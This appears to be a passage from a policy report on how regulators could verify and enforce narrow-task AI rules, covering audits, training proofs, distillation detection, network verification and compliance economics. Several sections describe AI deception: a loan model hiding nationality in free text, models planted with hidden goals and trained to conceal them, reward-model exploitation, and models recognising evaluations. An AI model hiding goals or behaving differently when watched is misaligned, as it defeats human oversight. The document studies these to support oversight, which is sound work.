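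The inspector also has to look for ways around the gate, starting with the model's permissions: which files it can read, which records it can change and which machines it can contact. A sorter only needs to read scans and write one label. If its account can also edit discharge records, the hospital has broken the rule even if the model never uses that access. The inspector also needs to check any free text the model writes before its final label, because in the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the model hid the applicant's nationality there.

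Software can enforce an authority restriction by blocking each action until a named clinician approves it. A log that nobody can edit afterwards records the recommendation, the approval and the time. An inspector can use the log to find actions that nobody approved, but not to tell whether the clinician looked at the case. If a radiologist accepts 98% of a sorter's labels, the log could look the same whether the sorter is right 98% of the time or the radiologist accepts nearly everything out of habit.

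The hospital can test whether a reviewer notices errors by planting some. Suppose it secretly replaces 40 correct labels with wrong ones, and a second radiologist stands by to correct any that the reviewer misses. A reviewer who normally notices nine errors in ten will catch about 36. A reviewer who catches none probably notices fewer than 8% of the sorter's real mistakes. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags.

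The inspector must also confirm that the hospital is using the model the regulator approved. An inspector with access to the machine can do this in seconds by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and comparing it with the approved model's hash. Any retraining changes the hash. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers and keeps the weights secret can use a cryptographic method that *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls verifiable inference. The vendor first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then prove that a particular output came from those weights and a particular input.

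### What training records can prove

Most evidence about training comes from the developer's own documents. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists what NASA researchers think an aviation certifier would need, including evidence about the requirements, data, choice of algorithm and test results. It covers only fixed networks trained offline by supervised learning, and doesn't say how much evidence would be enough for a given level of danger. An inspector reading documents like these will catch a developer that misunderstood the rule, but a dishonest developer can leave out a final month of reinforcement learning, just as a provider that assesses itself under the EU AI Act can describe its system favourably.

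An inspector could repeat the whole training run, but that would cost about as much as the original. Cryptographers have tried to use zero-knowledge proofs instead, which show that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. The developer would prove that it obtained the weights now in use by applying a stated algorithm to a fixed dataset. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that such proofs do not hide the training algorithm. That suits a training restriction, since the inspector wants to know the algorithm.

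These proofs are still too slow for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, a small image network by current standards. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years. Proofs are more practical when a developer adjusts only a small add-on to an existing model. For that case, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs that fail if the developer swaps in a forbidden example, skips an update or changes a setting.

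Liang and colleagues' method proves a model's test score rather than how the model was trained. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so it can't tune the model to the test. Producing a proof for the main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters took 131 seconds, and checking the proofs took less than half a second. A regulator could use this method to verify a vendor's claims about accuracy. It wouldn't help enforce a ban on RL, because a developer can prove the score of an RL-trained model just as easily.

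Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, accept a small chance of missing a violation in return for much lower overhead. Their software records signed fingerprints of the model before and after every update, along with a fingerprint of the data. It then repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that they follow the declared algorithm. On a model with 2 billion parameters, this lengthened training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%.

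If these random repetitions were the only check, a developer that made 100 forbidden updates would have a 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) chance of escaping detection. With 1,000 forbidden updates, the chance would fall to about 0.004%. The method should therefore catch a long secret stage of RL, as long as the developer can't tamper with the program that signs the records.

An inspector can't use a training record to detect what happened before the record began, so the inspector also has to know the starting weights. If those came from a model that another company trained by reinforcement learning, every later update could use supervised learning and the record would contain no violation. The inspector would need a record for the earlier model too, or proof that training began from random weights.

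A false dataset would cause a similar problem. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that the dataset is authentic, and notes that existing work on proofs of training does the same. The proof would still correctly show that the model was trained by supervised learning, even if the examples were decisions recorded from the forbidden discharge system.

### Recognising a copy

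If a supervised copy gives the same answer as the RL-trained original for every possible patient, no test of their answers can show which one was trained by RL. But most copies are imperfect, and a language model leaves traces in models trained on its writing. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and the model that supplies the outputs is called the teacher.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a suspect model with an earlier version of itself and measures how much more probability the suspect model assigns to text from each candidate teacher. In controlled tests with four candidates, this identified the true teacher almost every time, and the signal appeared after only 32 training examples. The same kind of measurement was unreliable without the earlier version. It also failed completely on real models when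 the researchers had only the final answers of the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and not its reasoning.

Those tests assumed that one of the candidates was the teacher. Rawat and colleagues found it harder to decide whether a model had learned from any of the candidates. Their accuracy was 83% when they had set the detection threshold using other students of the same teacher, but 61% when they had set it without that teacher's students.

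*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a method for identifying which model another model learned from, using only text the models write now. SCOUT replaces each word with its part of speech, counts sequences of three to five parts of speech, and looks for a candidate teacher whose patterns are unusually close to the suspect model's. The researchers tested it on 12 public models descended from two that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. Ten of the 12 had since gone through reward-based or self-play training without any more of R1's text.

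SCOUT picked R1 for all 12 models on each of four sets of questions. An earlier method based on similar patterns, from *Who Taught You That?* (2025), picked R1 for nine of them on mathematical questions but only one on conversational questions. Jang and colleagues caution that a model may still have learned from one of the candidates at an earlier stage even if SCOUT finds no match.

Most of this work, though impressive, would not help with the hospital's copied discharge model. That model answers only yes or no, so its output has no grammar to analyse. Its teacher may also be a private system that no inspector has seen. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes a method that uses the student's weights and needs neither the teacher's weights nor the training data, but it still tests for copying from a given teacher. None of these methods detects RL itself.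 A regulator that wants to restrict training should require developers to keep verifiable records from the first update, because it may not be able to reconstruct the history later.

### Search inside a model

Even a complete and accurate training record may not show what a model has learned to do, as Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training is a search for weights that score well. If the problems are varied enough, a model can score well by running its own search, comparing possible answers and picking the one that best meets some internal criterion. The paper calls such a model a mesa-optimizer.

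Training tests the internal criterion only through the model's results, so the criterion may match the developer's objective on the training data but differ from it elsewhere. In the worst case, a model that recognised it was in training could perform well to keep its criterion unchanged. So a supervised model with three labels might contain the kind of optimization the narrow-task rule is meant to exclude. According to the paper, this is probably less common in narrow systems, because when the cases are all similar, training can build in rules of thumb that work for every case, and searching adds little.

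There is good evidence that networks can learn to look ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the chess program Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). In some positions, the network internally represented the best move two turns ahead, and interfering with that representation affected the move it chose. It did this in a single pass, without the separate search program that Leela normally uses. The network was searching for good chess moves, as its developers intended, so the study doesn't show that it had a hidden goal. It is still only a theoretical possibility that a scan sorter might search for something its developers never wanted.

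### Audits for hidden goals

Researchers plant hidden goals in AI systems to measure how well auditors can find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the models that score its answers, and to conceal this. Three of the four auditing teams discovered the objective, and the team that did not had no access to the model's weights or training data.

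In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. Each version had been given one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as loyalty to a country, and then trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used a second language model to write many pieces of text for the tested model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools for reading the model's internal activity helped with some of the easier cases but did worse overall than the best prompting tools.

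The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model even when it was new, so a stronger one might do better. But allowing it ten guesses was generous. An inspector who reported ten suspicions about a product, nine of which might be false, would have little basis for withdrawing it. Sheshadri and colleagues also planted every behaviour by supervised training, so a ban on RL would not have prevented any of them.

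### Models that suspect a test

Ordinary testing is less informative when a model can recognise a test and behave differently. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. In an audit, Anthropic looked for internal signs that awareness of a test had influenced a substantive choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. An inspector who doesn't know the direction and size of the effect can't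 correct the test results for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A narrow interface lets the inspector avoid this problem, even when the model behind it is large. After the model has labelled a month of real referral letters, the hospital can draw a random sample and ask doctors to label those letters again. Because the sample is drawn afterwards, the model's labels cannot depend on which letters are checked. The check is practical because a doctor can judge a label quickly, whereas judging an agent's 200 changes to the booking system could take days.

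Like the weekly checks on acne prescriptions in Utah, this kind of sampling can easily miss rare errors.

### Proving what a small network will do

An inspector can sometimes prove that a small, fixed network cannot make a particular mistake. The standard example is ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues examined an early prototype.

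Engineers first worked out the system's advice by solving an optimization problem that balanced the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts. The resulting table took up more than 2 gigabytes, so they replaced it by training 45 small networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network therefore copies an optimizer's decisions, and restrictions on training work worst for such copies. This matters less here because inspectors can check the networks' behaviour directly.

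A network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction it lies in, the direction it is heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses among the 45 networks according to its previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. The chosen network gives a score to each of five advisories, and the lowest score wins:

- clear of conflict
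- weak left
- weak right
- strong left
- strong right

One desirable property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and the five inputs are within stated ranges. Testing can't establish this, because the ranges contain infinitely many combinations. Katz and colleagues instead had a program search for a violation, meaning any set of inputs within the ranges for which "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score and so becomes the network's advice. If no such inputs exist, the property holds.

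Each network contains 300 units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. Once the program, Reluplex, fixes which units are passing numbers on, the rest of the network is a set of linear equations that a standard method can solve. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, but Reluplex fixes a unit only when it has to and rules out large groups of combinations at once. For this property, it split the problem only about 1,240 times per network and found no violation in any of the 42 networks tested.

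| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| Distant, much slower aircraft: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41; time ran out for 4 | 110 hours |
| Aircraft close and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violation found | 11 hours |
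| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Time ran out | Not reported |

The violation was a real mistake, which the researchers expected retraining to correct. Another property failed for 35 of 36 networks because it wrongly excluded acceptable behaviour. An inspector can therefore prove only what somebody has specified, and the specification may be wrong. The proofs also cover only the advice, not whether an aircraft that follows it will avoid a collision. Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic leave some further doubt.

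Verification tools can now attempt much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest whose benchmarks still included ACAS Xu, whose networks have about 13,000 weights each, but also VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million. The organisers still call neural network verification an open problem. They award 10 points for a right answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one.

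Tools for checking large image networks usually try to prove much weaker statements than the one about aircraft directly ahead. They typically try to show that a single image keeps its label if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. A hospital could use such a proof to show that slight noise would not change the label on one patient's scan, but the proof would not apply to the next patient's scan.

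Suppose a developer replaced ACAS Xu with a language model that reads a written description of the encounter and produces the same five advisories. Its outputs would be restricted in the same way, but it would be much harder to verify. With 70 billion weights, the model would be about five million times as large as one of the original networks, and size would not be the only obstacle. An inspector can define "directly ahead" as a range of angles for a network with five inputs, but for a language model the definition would have to cover every description of an aircraft ahead, in any wording and alongside any other text, and nobody knows how to write that as a set of equations.

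The inspector could require a second gate that lets in only five numbers, each rounded to one of 20 values. That would leave 3.2 million possible inputs, and at ten a second the inspector could test a fixed copy of the model on all of them in less than four days. But a small network can do any task with inputs this limited, so a language model isn't needed. Hospitals want language models for tasks such as reading referral letters, where the input can't be reduced to five numbers.

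## Would the rule survive competition?

Even a precise rule that inspectors can check may not last if the hospitals, banks and armies that break it do better than those that obey it. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the rule-breakers would do better. He uses "tool AI" for a system that only answers questions, as a classifier does, while people review its answers and act on them. An "agent AI" acts by itself and learns from the results.

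The developers of a tool AI in this sense don't use RL, and nothing happens until a person decides. Gwern has a separate argument against each restriction.

### Removing the person

The argument against waiting for a person is economic and relies on Amdahl's law from computing, which holds that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the firm's speed, while a rival without an overseer doesn't have this limit.

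Overseers also become less useful as systems improve. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which each player is a person working with a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players left most of the work to the program and picked among its suggestions. By about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponent had made a mistake, sometimes just clicking on the wrong square.

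Amdahl's law can also weaken Gwern's argument. Suppose a scan sorter takes one second, the radiologist takes five minutes, and the patient then waits six hours for a bed. Removing the radiologist shortens the whole process by just over 1%. Saving labor is a better reason to do it. If the hospital reads 100,000 scans a year, five minutes on each adds up to about 8,300 hours, the work of four or five full-time radiologists. The pressure to remove human review in medicine therefore comes mainly from its cost, while speed matters most in trading and combat.

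### Learning by acting

Gwern's argument against banning RL is that systems learn more when they can choose what to do. AlphaGo, for example, reached professional strength by learning to predict moves in recorded human games, and became superhuman only by playing against itself. A model that imitates experts also gets few examples of how to recover from the worst mistakes, because experts avoid them.

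Even a classifier can benefit from choosing its own examples. Suppose it has to learn the severity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, above which radiologists call a scan urgent. It needs roughly 1,000 labels to locate the cut-off to within 0.001 if the scans are chosen at random. If it can choose which scan a radiologist labels next, it needs only about ten, because each label can halve the remaining range. A rule requiring a fixed set of examples would forbid this, even though the classifier only requests labels.

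Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always choose not to act. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back and enough time to make up for what it loses by experimenting. Neither assumption is safe in intensive care, where an experiment could kill a patient and the records may be misleading.

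The proof also compares systems only by the reward, so an agent that achieves shorter hospital stays may still be worse for patients. Competition could favour it anyway, because a hospital comparing two vendors can see the average stay at their other sites more easily than whether patients there went home too early.

### Where advice still sells

Many developers now build agents deliberately. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI, says this makes business sense because users want agents. Google's cooling system first advised staff and later controlled the equipment itself, which is the path Gwern predicts.

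But advice-only products are still in use. Hospitals buy risk scores, banks buy credit scores, and drivers use route planners, the standard example of a tool AI. Gwern's reading list also includes the opposite view. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

The law supports part of this market. For example, the US exemption for software that a doctor can review saves money for developers who don't automate the decision. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

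Sales figures can also make it look as though people still decide more than they do. A driver who follows every instruction from a route planner is carrying out its plan. Gwern points out that the more people trust a tool, the less they check it. A hospital could keep buying a product labelled "advice" long after its doctors had stopped questioning what the product recommends.

### What would make a company comply?

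A company that cares only about profit will obey a rule if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose a vendor can earn an extra $2 million a year by selling an RL-trained discharge system as a supervised one. To deter this, the penalty has to exceed $40 million if the regulator has a 5% chance of catching the vendor each year, or $4 million if the chance is 50%.

A training restriction is therefore expensive to enforce when inspectors have only the developer's own documents. Verifiable training records would help a great deal. With them, random checks on 1% of updates would have a 63% chance of catching a vendor that made 100 forbidden updates, so a penalty of about $3.2 million would be enough to deter the vendor.

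Very large fines can't fully make up for weak inspection. A vendor worth $10 million cannot pay a $40 million fine. With a 5% chance of detection, the threat of losing the whole company deters the vendor only from violations worth less than $500,000 a year to it.

Mistaken accusations weaken the rule further, because obeying it no longer protects a company from penalties. If the regulator catches 5% of violators but also penalises 2% of honest vendors, breaking the rule adds only three percentage points to a vendor's risk of being penalised. The penalty then has to exceed $67 million to deter violations. A regulator should be wary of relying on behavioural tests to guess how a developer trained its model, since it can end up accusing honest vendors.

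The gain from breaking the rule also depends on what rivals do. Suppose breaking it is worth $2 million a year to a vendor while its rivals obey, but $6 million once they break it, because a vendor that still obeys loses customers to them. With a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of $8 million, the expected penalty is $4 million, so the vendor gains from breaking the rule only if its rivals do too.

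| What rivals do | Gain from breaking the rule | Expected penalty | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | $2 million | $4 million | Obey |
| Break the rule | $6 million | $4 million | Break it |

The same law, inspectors and fine can thus produce an industry that obeys or one that doesn't. Once most vendors are breaking the rule, the regulator needs a penalty above $12 million to make them comply again. It is cheaper to enforce the rule strictly from the first day, before anyone has lost customers by obeying it.

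### When the rule-breaker is a state

Nobody can fine a powerful state the way a regulator fines a vendor, but other states can restrict trade with it or stop obeying the rule themselves. If they stop obeying, the same inequality applies, with the loss of the rival's restraint as the penalty. Suppose each of two armies values the other's restraint at $10 billion and could gain $2 billion by secretly breaking an agreement. The agreement deters both only if each has more than a 20% chance of detecting the other's violation.

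The chance of detecting a violation depends on what the agreement restricts. Outsiders may learn that an autonomous weapon attacked people instead of warships, but they are very unlikely to learn whether its developers used reinforcement learning. Restrictions on training are therefore the hardest for states to enforce on each other.

An agreement also needs willing governments. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump told other leaders that AI has "some bad elements" and that people must manage them carefully. He added that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The headline of Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) uses "robust" instead of "globalist". The difference matters because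 a government can oppose global rules and still adopt strict national ones. But Trump also rejected "anything to control and stifle" the technology, which could include a national narrow-task rule.

Trump has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, Hürriyet Daily News reports. China's president, Xi Jinping, called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Such a call is easy to make and doesn't show that China would accept inspections. A government that believes it is in a race will restrict its rival more readily than itself. Days before the speech, for example, the US had moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips.

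### Models that anyone can download

A national rule also has to cover models made abroad. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model and run it without the developer's help. In a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product without disclosing where it came from.

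The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. They had ordinary commercial reasons for doing so. The committees' chairmen acknowledged in the July letter announced in House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) that such models can offer competitive capabilities at lower cost and with more customization. Mark Montgomery, a security expert Smalley interviewed, expects companies and utilities to "ignore security and safety issues" to save money at the start.

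The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison supports the chairmen's case for building up American models, and their main concerns are Chinese influence and cyberattacks, but a renamed model is just as hard to trace if it comes from another country.

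This difficulty is serious for a training restriction. US regulators have little power over a developer in China, and a hospital that buys a product containing a renamed model may not know that the model was trained by RL. The rule would have to bind the hospital and its vendor as well as the original developer. One of the chairmen's 12 recommendations, an AI bill of materials, would help. It would list the AI components in a product, and an inspector could use it to identify which earlier model to investigate.

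Limits built into a model offer little protection. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that anyone can remove the safeguards from one powerful Chinese open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A hospital is safer with its own controls outside the model.

Most of these proposals sort models by country of origin. The chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, whatever their task. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Neither approach would stop a hospital from buying an American RL system that shortens stays.

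### How quickly a government can stop a model

The US government has shown that it can withdraw a model within hours if a single company runs it. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), an opinion piece, explains that the company couldn't filter users by nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

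The Commerce Department required Anthropic, by letter, to obtain an export licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented. An official later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes.

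Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government seemed worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had seen the method expose only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, but it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models if they follow a clear and fair process set out in law.

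The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The opinion piece instead takes the reversal as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. Both explanations could be true, and the public record doesn't show how much each one mattered.

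The order named two models and a class of users but did not distinguish between tasks. A hospital that used Fable 5 only to sort referral letters into three classes would have lost access along with everyone else, but it could have kept using an older Anthropic model as an agent. To restrict models by task, the government would need to know what each customer does with them.

The government could not have withdrawn an open-weight model this way either, because copies would have stayed on other people's computers. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers described Washington's power over the hosted models as a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. Using this power often could therefore push customers towards models that no government can switch off.

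A decision that few people have to approve is also easy to reverse, and companies can't plan around rules they haven't seen. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's wider arrangements for reviewing new models as a licensing system in practice. In October, the framework behind that system was still unpublished, and it was unclear which models it covered.

### What makes a restriction last?

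A durable rule makes violations easier to detect, more costly or less rewarding. Several arrangements can do this, and each has a weakness.

| Arrangement | Why it helps | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | A maker earns nothing until it has shown that it complies | The maker retrains the system after approval |
| Few suppliers | Inspectors can examine each one closely | Every customer shares the same supplier's mistakes |
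| Liability for harm | Injured people and their lawyers look for violations too | Nobody notices the harm |
| Insurance | An insurer can demand tests and records before it offers cover | One shared error causes too many claims at once |
| Procurement terms | A buyer can refuse a product without waiting for a new law | The buyer wants fewer limits |
| Rivals under the same rule | Obeying doesn't lose customers | Some rivals are abroad or hard to inspect |

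Requiring approval before sale changes companies' incentives the most, because a company that can't produce the evidence can't sell its product, even if no inspector ever catches it breaking a rule. This approach suits aircraft, which have few makers and long development times, but it suits hospital software less well because a vendor may want to update a model every month.

Liability is weakest for self-fulfilling predictions, because the family of a patient who dies as predicted may never think of suing. Shared errors are hard to insure, because an insurer that could pay a few claims every year might go bankrupt if all the claims came at once.

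Procurement terms depend on what the buyer wants. The Pentagon used its power as a buyer to demand fewer limits from Anthropic. A private company may instead want to keep AI agents out. The news site The Record reported in November that United Airlines would block customers from using them because of cyber threats. A ban like this can last even in a competitive market because it protects the company that imposes it.

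Recent rule changes in three areas don't fit Gwern's prediction neatly. Aviation's standards committee plans to add reinforcement learning as it works out what evidence such systems need. The FDA relaxed its rule on lists after complaints about artificial choices and burdens on developers. The EU delayed its duties for high-risk systems because standards were late, while businesses lobbied for more time. The hope of better evidence seems to have driven the change in aviation. Cost probably mattered more in the other two cases, along with a lack of preparation in the EU. Competition may have added to the lobbying, but there is no good evidence in any of the three cases that regulators gave way because a company using a forbidden system was beating those that obeyed the rules.
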